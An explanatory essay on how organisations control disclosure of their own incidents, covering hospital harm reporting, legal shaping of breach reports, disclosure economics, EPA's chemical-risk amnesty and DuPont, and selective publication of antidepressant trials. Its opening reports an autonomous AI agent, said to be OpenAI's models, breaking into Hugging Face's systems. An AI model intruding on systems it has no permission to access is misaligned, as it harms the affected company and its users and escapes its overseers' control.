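# Self-controlled incident disclosure and third-party custody of safety reports

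## What it means for an organisation to control its own incident reports

Incident disclosure is the practice of telling outsiders about events in which an organisation, or a system it runs, caused harm or failed in a way that could have. In many fields, disclosure is self-controlled, meaning that the organisation responsible for the incident decides whether others learn of it, when, and in how much detail. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, the AI developer OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about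 it, OpenAI would have decided whether to tell the public, subject to any applicable reporting laws.

Before an organisation publishes an incident report, someone has to notice the incident, classify it as reportable, write and keep a record of it, decide to publish, and edit the text for release. The incident can be lost at any of these five stages without anyone making a false statement.

### From the event to the published report

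An organisation can report only the incidents it notices, and it largely decides for itself how hard to look. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG), a government watchdog, studied 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, whom hospitals had discharged in October 2018. Its reviewers found that 299 of the patients had suffered harm events, and asked the hospitals about those events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered about 266 events. Of these, 49% were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the reviewers could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. Hospitals were no more likely to capture a serious event than a temporary one.

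AI developers rely heavily on automated monitors, which have gaps. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, meaning incidents that could have caused harm but did not.

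Staff may notice an event but not report it because they decide that it does not count as harm. This was the explanation for 46% of the events that the hospitals missed; for another 18%, capturing such events was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of these omissions to narrow definitions of harm. For example, a nurse who regards a bad drug reaction as a known side effect may treat it properly but not report it, so the incident figures omit it.

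When the law supplies the definition, firms can exploit its loopholes and vague wording. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key, which made the encryption useless. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Carmakers similarly exploited vagueness when the US road-safety regulator asked for documents on safety defects. They denied that the problems were safety-related, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for those same problems.

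Staff may notice an incident and take it seriously, yet it may still never be written up. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators about what happens after a cyberattack. In the United States, lawyers often direct the investigation, partly because courts protect some communications with a lawyer from use in a lawsuit. All 23 breach lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage the forensic firm to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than one case in twenty, because it would record "all the screw ups".

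The reports that investigators do write are also a biased sample. Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the client's defences had been robust, and less willing when the findings were very bad or a lawsuit looked likely. This evidence comes from 23 lawyers, so it cannot establish how common the practice is across all breaches. But the motive they described was fear that a plaintiff would obtain the report, which applies to any organisation that expects to be sued.

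Once a record exists, someone decides who sees it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers a sample of 266 harm events, of which hospitals had definitely captured 94. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside authority, but they reported five, breaching the rules in the other ten cases. They voluntarily reported seven of the remaining 79. Outside bodies therefore received 12 reports, fewer than one for every twenty harm events, though they may have received a few more about events whose handling the reviewers could not establish. The hospitals had not captured about 130 of the events, so nobody there had considered whether to report them.

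Whoever controls the text can also decide how much a reader learns from it. Almost all the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said that lawyers and investigators drafted reports jointly, and that the lawyers asked for changes to language that might support liability. One gave the guideline as "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Some of this is ordinary care over loose phrasing. But a report that omits the server's vulnerability can mislead readers about what went wrong, even if every sentence is true. Redaction, the removal of information before others see a report, has the same effect, but blacked-out lines, unlike redrafted sentences, leave a visible gap.

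### Where custody, mandatory reporting and audit act

Outsiders can reduce this control in three main ways. Third-party custody means that a body that is neither the reporting organisation nor the authority that could punish it holds the original reports or records. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to report defined incidents to an authority by a deadline, whether or not the public sees the report. In an audit, an outsider checks whether records are true and complete. The three act at different stages, but they are easy to confuse because each gives information to someone outside the organisation.

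| Stage | Third-party custody | Mandatory reporting | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | None | Little direct effect | Can find missed incidents, given access to raw data |
| Classifying | None | The law sets the definition | Can test how staff applied the definition |
| Recording | Preserves the original once someone files it | Requires a minimum record | Can expose gaps and alterations |
| Releasing | The holder can release what its rules allow | The authority must receive the report | Depends on the auditor's right to publish |
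| Wording | The original survives for comparison | Set questions narrow the choice | Can compare the text with the evidence |

Custody protects a report only after somebody has filed it, and it does not make a partial account complete. The US space agency NASA holds confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but it does not verify or validate them, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*.

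A legal duty to report formally stops an organisation from choosing what counts as an incident or staying silent about it. In practice, the organisation still has to notice incidents and decide whether they meet the legal definition. The hospitals made only five of 15 required reports, which shows how weak such a duty can be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, also cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. A duty can even reduce the records it depends on. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they fear that a court will see it.

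An audit can reach furthest back because the auditor can start from the events themselves. HHS OIG sampled patients before checking the hospitals' files, which is how it found that half of the events were missing from them. What an audit can find depends largely on its scope, meaning the dates, questions and data the auditor may examine. An auditor who sees only the incident log can confirm that every entry is accurate and still miss incidents that were never logged.

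### Why a count of disclosed incidents is not a rate of failure

Disclosed incidents are easy to count, and it is tempting to rank organisations by the result. The trouble is that the count mixes how often things fail with how much of the failure gets through. If N is the true number of incidents, then the number disclosed is

D = N × a × b × c × d

where a is the share that staff notice, b the share of those that they classify as reportable, c the share of those that they record, and d the share of the recorded ones that the organisation releases. (Wording changes what each report tells a reader, and leaves the number alone.)

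A developer can have more incidents than another and still publish fewer reports. Suppose one developer has 200 incidents in a year. It notices 20% of them, classifies half of those as reportable, records all the reportable ones and releases half of them, so it publishes 10. A second developer has 50 incidents, notices 80% of them, classifies three quarters of those as reportable, and records and releases all of these. It publishes 30, three times as many as the first developer, from a quarter as many incidents. Even a complete count would have to be divided by a measure of exposure, such as flights, patients or hours of use, to give a rate.

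HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in the US suffered harm in October 2008 and a quarter did in October 2018, so the true rate barely changed. But hospitals failed to capture 86% of harm events in a 2012 review and 49% in a 2025 review, TechTarget reported. The comparison is rough because the later review also counted events as captured if surveillance systems other than incident reporting had caught them. Even so, someone who saw only the hospitals' own tallies could have mistaken better detection for a surge in harm.

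A fall in the number of reports can be just as misleading, because it may reflect less reporting rather than fewer incidents. In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to reveal the contents of occurrence reports, the aviation term for incident reports, under freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had dropped to half the 1996 figure, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007).

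The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises against using the reports that NASA holds to determine distributions or trends, though it considers them useful for identifying hazards. Awareness of the system and motivation to report vary across parts of aviation, and some people file partly to reduce their own culpability for a violation. NASA's choices also affect the figures, since under 20% of submitted reports enter the ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. A count of genuine incidents does still give a minimum for how many occurred.

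### Reasons for confidentiality

The Danish episode is also good evidence for keeping some reports confidential, because exposure made people less willing to report. Operators complained, the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information, and reporting halved. Parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes the new system, which obliged people to report and in return promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Doctors appear to feel the same pressure. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court proceedings. The survey asked about hypothetical behaviour, so it is weaker evidence than the Danish drop, but it also supports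 confidentiality. In both cases, learning from failures conflicts with punishing them, and Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems manage to do both.

Security is a more immediate reason to withhold details, because a detailed account of a weakness helps attackers until the weakness is fixed. Bommasani and colleagues accept this for specific vulnerabilities, which they would disclose first to the people able to fix them. They see little danger in publishing general descriptions of risk, and they reject the idea that secrecy alone keeps systems safe. Hugging Face, for instance, published the two routes the intruder had used and said it had closed them.

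An honest explanation of a failure may reveal trade secrets about how a product works. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish information that rivals already know, which a company can publish with little harm to itself, from sensitive commercial information, which it could give to a government with good information security. They also argue that AI companies could become more open with little or no harm to security, privacy or competitiveness, because the industry's norms are still immature. They offer no measurements to support this judgement.

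They are perhaps too relaxed about privacy when it comes to incidents. They say that most of the information they want from developers involves no personal data, with an exception for detailed usage data. But what an investigator most needs is often a log of what a user asked and what an AI system then did, which is detailed usage data. Sidhu and colleagues add that removing names may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

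These are reasons to keep particular facts from particular people: an unpatched flaw from attackers, a design from competitors, a name from an employer or a prosecutor. None of them requires the organisation responsible for the incident to be the only holder of the full report. But under present American law, giving a report to an outsider can forfeit its protection in court, which is why the lawyers in the study by Schwarcz and colleagues so often refused to give anything in writing to insurers, regulators or the police. Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law protect the working papers of an incident response, whether or not a lawyer is involved, and in exchange require the firm to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis.

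## When staying silent pays: the economics of voluntary disclosure

Fear of lawsuits gives firms a reason to keep incident reports to themselves. Yet a well-known argument in economics holds that silence should not help them, because customers, insurers and investors will assume the worst of a firm that says nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981 for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. If the argument held for incidents, outsiders could safely let firms decide what to disclose.

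### Why silence ought to fail

Suppose every firm has a safety record worth between 0 and 100, where 100 is best and all values are equally likely. Each firm knows its own record and can publish it or say nothing, but it cannot publish a false one. If nobody published, outsiders would value every firm at the average, 50, so any firm with a record above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those firms have published, outsiders know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 50, and value them at 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing, after which outsiders value the remaining silent firms at 12.5. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

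It depends on several assumptions:

- Every firm knows its own record, and outsiders know that it knows.
- Outsiders can verify what a firm publishes.
- Publishing costs nothing, apart from the effect of the news itself.
- Outsiders agree on what makes one record better than another.
- Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence.

Incident reports routinely violate some of these conditions. Publishing is expensive for a company that expects a plaintiff to use the report in court, and outsiders can seldom verify a text that the company's lawyers have edited. But even when publishing is free and every published word is true, unravelling can fail simply because outsiders are unsure whether the company knows anything.

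### When the firm might not know

Ronald Dye showed this in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the result in 1988. Suppose that each of the same firms learns its record only with probability q, and that a firm that has learned nothing cannot prove it. The silent firms then include both those that don't know their records, which average 50, and those hiding records they know are poor.

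Let x be the value that outsiders put on a silent firm. A firm that knows its record publishes it if it is above x and hides it otherwise, so the hidden records lie between 0 and x and average x/2. For outsiders to be right on average, x must equal the mean record of the two groups together:

x = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (x/100) × (x/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (x/100)]

which gives

x = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

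| Chance that a firm knows its record (q) | Firms that know stay silent below | Share of silent firms that are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

Even when nine in ten firms know their own records, those with the worst 24% of records can stay silent, because outsiders might mistake them for firms that don't know theirs. This lowers the value outsiders place on the firms that don't know. When half of firms know their records, the other half's records average 50, but outsiders value them at 41.

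Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the same logic to dangerous products. In their model, consumers think too badly of firms that have not tested and too well of firms that have tested and hidden the result. A firm that had not tested would like to prove it, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this, because the auditor could not find out everything the firm knows. They think the state would have a better chance of finding out, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

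Organisations such as hospitals miss many of their own incidents, so ignorance is often a believable excuse for silence. When one of them reports nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it had no incidents, missed them or hid them. Silence therefore attracts less suspicion in fields where organisations miss more of their incidents.

The calculation so far also depends on outsiders working out what silence implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested whether people do this in a simple laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they judged this correctly. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they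 got repeated feedback.

Feedback of that kind is scarce outside the laboratory, because someone who wrongly trusts a silent company may never learn of the incident. Even a trusting minority can be enough to keep some firms silent. Suppose that every firm knows its record, so that unravelling should be complete, but a fifth of the audience always values silent firms at 50. A firm that cares about its audience's average opinion will then stay silent if its record is below about 17. If half the audience is that trusting, the cut-off rises to about 33. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers to interpret silence. A regulator might do this for incidents by listing the companies that have filed no reports.

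### What a reduced fine has to beat

If public opinion does not force incidents into the open, an authority can make reporting cheaper than getting caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add self-reporting to a standard model in which the authority detects violations only some of the time. In the simplest case, where a firm cares only about its expected costs, it reports a violation if

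r ≤ p × F

where r is the reduced fine for those who report, p the probability of detection and F the full fine. With a 10% chance of detection and a full fine of $10 million, silence costs the firm $1 million on average. It will therefore report if the reduced fine is $1 million or less.

A discount of this size need not encourage violations, since a firm considering one expects to lose $1 million whether it later reports or keeps quiet. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authority saves the cost of detecting people who come forward, and that those people face a sure penalty instead of a chance of a larger one, which is better for anyone who dislikes risk.

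Reputation can upset the bargain. Suppose that the firm will also lose $3 million in business if the public learns of the violation, whether from the firm's own report or from an investigation. Silence now costs 10% of $13 million, or $1.3 million on average. Reporting costs $3 million plus the fine, so the firm stays silent even if the authority waives the fine altogether. With L for the reputational loss, the condition becomes

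r ≤ p × F − (1 − p) × L

A zero fine satisfies it only when p is at least L/(F + L), which here is 3/13, or about 23%.

The authority could investigate more to raise the chance of detection above 23%. Or it could keep the reports confidential, so that a firm that reports avoids the $3 million loss. Even with a 10% chance of detection, the firm will then accept a reduced fine of up to p × (F + L), or $1.3 million. This is the economic case for combining confidentiality with limited immunity, a promise to waive or reduce the penalty for a violation that someone reports promptly. The United States combines the two for pilots. However, confidentiality keeps the public from learning which firm was at fault.

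Both versions of the condition assume that the firm cannot change the probability of detection. This is optimistic when the firm keeps the only logs, because it can lower that probability by logging less.

### The incentive not to look

A legal duty to disclose removes the option of silence, at least on paper, but Polinsky and Shavell object that it may also discourage firms from learning about their products' risks. In their model, a firm can pay to test how much harm its product is likely to do, and mandatory disclosure makes testing less attractive for two reasons. The firm can no longer publish a good result but withhold a bad one, so a bad result reduces its sales. A firm that hasn't tested also does better than under voluntary disclosure, because consumers no longer suspect it of hiding something.

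The example of the safety records gives a sense of the size. Suppose that a firm's profit rises one for one with the record that outsiders credit it with, and that outsiders think half of all firms have tested. Under voluntary disclosure, outsiders value an untested firm at 41.4. A firm that tests can publish any record above that and hide the rest, which brings it 58.6 on average, so it would pay up to 17.2 for the test. Under mandatory disclosure, untested and tested firms both average 50, and the test is worth nothing to the firm. (It keeps some value in Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, because the firm can adjust its price to the result.)

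They conclude that either rule can be better for society. A voluntary rule leads to more tests, some of which give consumers good news they would otherwise have lacked. The benefit can outweigh the harm from bad news that firms suppress, but they could not find a simple condition for when it does.

For incidents, I would expect the balance to favour disclosure more often than the model suggests.

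The advantage of a voluntary rule is that it produces more good news, but people exposed to a dangerous system mainly need the bad news. In the model, a product's danger is also fixed, whereas in practice a firm can often repair the fault that a test reveals, which gives it a reason to test under either rule.

The obvious reply to the objection is to make firms test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

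The chemical industry shows how wide such gaps can be. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order toxicity tests on chemicals it has identified as possible risks, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Programs and Priorities*. But in a 1994 review, *Toxic Substances Control Act*, Congress's audit office (GAO) found that the law did not require companies to test new chemicals and that they generally did not do so voluntarily. EPA had to estimate toxicity from chemicals with a similar structure, which was not always accurate. In 2005 GAO reported that the law still generally left EPA to obtain data on chemicals already on the market, which was costly and slow.

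### The 1991 amnesty for chemical makers

The same law did require companies, from January 1977, to tell EPA immediately if they obtained information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical posed a substantial risk to health or the environment. By 1991 the agency had concluded that some companies were wrongly discounting serious results, such as tumours in laboratory animals, by weighing them against other evidence. Companies complained that very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files.

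EPA responded with a one-time offer, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that joined would search its files and hand over any study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. EPA warned that it would pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

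These amounts were very low. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a later audit at Hewlett-Packard under a similar cap, which turned up nine reports of substantial risk. EPA said each would have been a million-dollar case without the cap. If a company would be fined $1 million if caught, disclosing and paying $6,000 is cheaper on average than staying silent once the chance of detection exceeds 0.6%, provided that publicity does the company little damage.

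The amnesty brought in about 10,500 reports, and 123 companies took part, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2014). EPA had received 16,063 reports in all by June 2005, so more than 28 years of ordinary reporting had produced only about 5,600, roughly half as many as the amnesty. Even if all 5,600 had arrived before 1991, companies would have submitted only about a third of the studies they later treated as reportable.

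That third is a rough figure. It is too high if some of the 5,600 reports came after 1991, or if companies outside the programme withheld old studies. It may be too low if companies submitted studies that the law did not cover. They had some reason to do this, because a company that submitted only animal studies reached the $1 million cap at its 167th and paid nothing for any more. Still, the earlier record would look like good compliance only if a very large part of the 10,500 were over-reporting.

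Ordinary reporting later increased. A later edition of EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* puts the total at 25,222 by mid-December 2025. Together with the earlier totals, this implies about 200 ordinary reports a year up to mid-2005 and about 500 a year from late 2013 to late 2025. Better compliance could explain the rise, but so could more testing or EPA's revised guidance.

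### What DuPont kept back

The chemical company DuPont joined the amnesty and settled under it in 1996, but EPA later accused it of having withheld some of its most important findings. These concerned PFOA, a chemical DuPont had used since 1951 in connection with Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. According to EPA's head of enforcement, Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*, DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies in 1981 and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. He wrote that by 1987 DuPont also understood that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed.

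In 1997 EPA asked DuPont for the known toxicological information on PFOA, and DuPont left the 1981 results out of its answer. EPA learned of them only in March 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water. DuPont maintained that the results merely confirmed animal data it had already submitted. During settlement talks, DuPont sent EPA 41 boxes of material. EPA found three more studies in them, all on rats, and said DuPont should have reported them.

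At the maximum daily rate, nearly twenty years of silence about the placenta results alone could theoretically have brought a penalty of $183.8 million. EPA settled all eight alleged violations for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million for environmental projects. Nakayama attributed the gap to the risk of losing in court. EPA had never persuaded a judge to impose the daily maximum for this kind of violation, and a five-year time limit might have cut the largest claim to $16.6 million.

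The amnesty weakened the claim about drinking water. EPA had issued amendments and waivers over five years, and DuPont argued that these documents exempted it from enforcement over environmental contamination. The judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of them, and EPA agreed to calculate penalties on that claim only for 1992 to 1996.

The settlement does not establish why DuPont held the results back, but the self-reporting condition may explain why an amnesty with low fines could collect thousands of studies and miss these. Suppose a company puts the chance of exposure at 10% and expects a penalty of $10.25 million if it is caught. Even if the authority waives the fine, reporting saves the company money only if the publicity would cost it less than about $1.1 million. Publicity about a rat study of a minor chemical might cost less than that, but evidence that a chemical used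 for Teflon reaches unborn children could cost far more in lawsuits and lost sales.

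## Drug trials: unfavourable results left unpublished

Outsiders could not tell what share of its bad news DuPont withheld, because they had no full list of what the company knew. They sometimes can for drug trials, because a regulator has such a list. A company that pays for a trial has similar control over disclosure, though a trial in which a drug fails to help patients is not usually an incident.

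To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must tell the FDA in advance about every trial it intends to use in its application, including what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. Afterwards it must report the results by those methods and supply the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse independently. The company therefore cannot drop a trial that went badly or replace a disappointing measure with a more favourable one. These rules did not apply to articles in medical journals, on which doctors rely. Comparing FDA records with journal articles shows what the journals left out, at least for approved drugs.

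### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA's reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, the team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under freedom of information law. The FDA had known these results for years, but that did little to help doctors choose a drug.

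The team then searched medical databases for an article on each trial, and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance. All but one of these were published in a journal. The FDA had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Only three of these were published as such, 22 were not published, and 11 were published as if they had been positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

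In each of those 11 trials, the drug failed on the trial's main outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a favourable one. This is misleading because a trial that measures many outcomes will often produce a favourable result by luck. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks favourable is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

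Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They used the effect size, which is

g = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The FDA's data gave an effect size of 0.31 for all the trials together, while the journal articles gave 0.41, about a third more. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

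Unpublished trials account for only part of this gap. In the FDA's data, the published trials alone had an effect size of 0.37, so leaving trials out produced roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration. The other 0.04, about 40% of the total, came from how the articles described the published trials, and a check for missing trials alone would not have detected it.

Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the journals had overstated a real benefit. An error of this size still matters to anyone planning further trials, because a trial needs about 95 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, and about 165 to detect one of 0.31.

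The comparison cannot show whether companies held articles back or journals rejected them. The count of 22 may be slightly too high, because the team excluded articles that covered several trials. Small size is unlikely to explain why trials went unpublished, since the typical unpublished trial had 146 patients and the typical published one had 153.

### Newer antidepressants

A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half the trials were positive, much as in the earlier study, but journals had published far more of the unfavourable ones.

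| Drugs and FDA verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as favourable despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer, positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer, not positive | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The share of unfavourable trials that were published as unfavourable rose from about a tenth to almost half. (The follow-up gives the older figure as 4 of 37, while the original gave 3 of 36.) The exaggeration of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the team counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, but this test is lenient because the FDA tends to approve doses that did well.

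The remaining problems all involved two of the four drugs, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. Five vilazodone trials and one desvenlafaxine trial never appeared in a journal. Two other desvenlafaxine trials, both with unfavourable results, appeared only in a single article that pooled their data. The article also changed how the analysis handled patients who dropped out, which made the pooled result statistically significant. It did report the two trials' separate results, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

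For the two newest drugs, journals reported every trial, and each report matched the FDA's verdict. That is encouraging, but two drugs are too few to show the problem has gone away, and the study did not look at how companies reported side effects.

### Study 329

Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil), shows most clearly how an unfavourable trial becomes a favourable article. From 1994 the manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham (later GlaxoSmithKline, or GSK), compared paroxetine with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. A largely ghostwritten 2001 article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for such patients.

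*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from the company's records, following the original plan. Over eight weeks, patients on paroxetine improved by 10.7 points on a standard depression scale, and those on placebo by 9.1. The difference was small enough to be chance, and less than the four points the plan had treated as large enough to matter to patients. Paroxetine did no better than placebo on the other outcomes in the plan.

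The article reported success on four outcomes that were not in the plan. According to the company's internal report, staff had added them about two months before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. If so, the choice was less suspect, because nobody could have picked the outcomes based on their results. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time that would confirm when the outcomes were added, but never received one.

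The reanalysis also found more patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour:

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 1 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 2 |

Information was lost at several points between the clinic and the journal. Doctors described each problem on a patient's case form, and company staff copied the descriptions into a list. For 31 paroxetine patients, the list included only 136 of the 159 adverse events on the forms. Staff then translated the doctors' words into standard terms, and the company's coding system turned suicidal behaviour into "emotional lability". Finally, the article left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness.

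The finding that paroxetine did not work is very solid. The figures in the reanalysis matched those in the company's own report, so the dispute is only about which outcomes should count. The number of suicidal patients depends more on judgement, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that it would change with different decisions about borderline cases or about events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. They also declared that two of them had done paid or expert work for GSK's opponents in lawsuits over the drug. Still, even the company's internal count of suicidal patients was higher than the one in the article. GSK has denied that the article was false, fraudulent or misleading.

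The article mattered because the company used it to sell the drug. New York's attorney general said doctors wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in one year, after marketing that claimed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety", according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015). The FDA had never approved paroxetine for patients under 18, and in 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to misleading labelling on this point as part of a $3 billion settlement covering several drugs. Prosecutors also alleged that GSK had helped prepare a misleading article and had not made data available from two other trials in which paroxetine failed to help young patients. These remained allegations after the settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3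 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

None of this led the journal to withdraw the article. It attached its first official warning, an "expression of concern", in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and the journal had not finished its own review when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) appeared. According to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*, the same lawyer has since sued again to make the publisher attach a corrective notice before selling access.

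### Registration and the 2007 law

Trial registration is meant to prevent such cases by making the plan public before the results are known. The company or institution responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, enters the trial in a public database and lists the outcomes it intends to measure. The main American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that sponsors had registered in advance. The following year, the rate of registration rose by 73% in five months.

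The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 then made it a legal duty to register many trials and post their results. It covers trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, but exempts the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors generally have one year to post results after they finish collecting data on the main outcome. According to Gottfried's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), they must post tables showing how many patients took part and dropped out, the results for the main and secondary outcomes, and the adverse events. The duty applies to unfavourable results and to products that never reach the market, according to the National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). It therefore covers failed drugs, which Turner's comparisons had to leave out.

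The trials of newer antidepressants hint that registration works. The 2022 study lists a registry number for eight of the 15 unfavourable trials. All eight were published in a journal, six as unfavourable results and two in the pooled desvenlafaxine article. Only one of the seven trials without a number was published. The numbers are very small, and the unregistered trials may be older, from a time when leaving an unfavourable result unpublished was more acceptable. Turner and colleagues think the policy changes probably played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to it anyway.

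Posting all trial results online can also free researchers from relying on journals. GSK has had to do this for every trial it sponsored. In *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used the complete set of results to assess paroxetine.

### Missing results and uncollected fines

The duty to post results had little force for its first decade. According to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, it became effective in practice only for trials whose results were due after January 2018. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017.

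Many sponsors still do not comply. In April 2026 the FDA announced that ClinicalTrials.gov had no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law and were past their deadline. RTTNews' *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (2026) reported that the agency had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The percentage understates the delay, because a trial whose results arrived years late counts as reported. It also leaves out trials that nobody registered.

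Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. That is plausible given the history of antidepressants, but the FDA's figure does not prove it, because outsiders do not know what the missing results would show and public money paid for some of the trials. The National Law Review lists more mundane reasons for missing results, such as sponsors losing track of deadlines and taking too long to clean their data.

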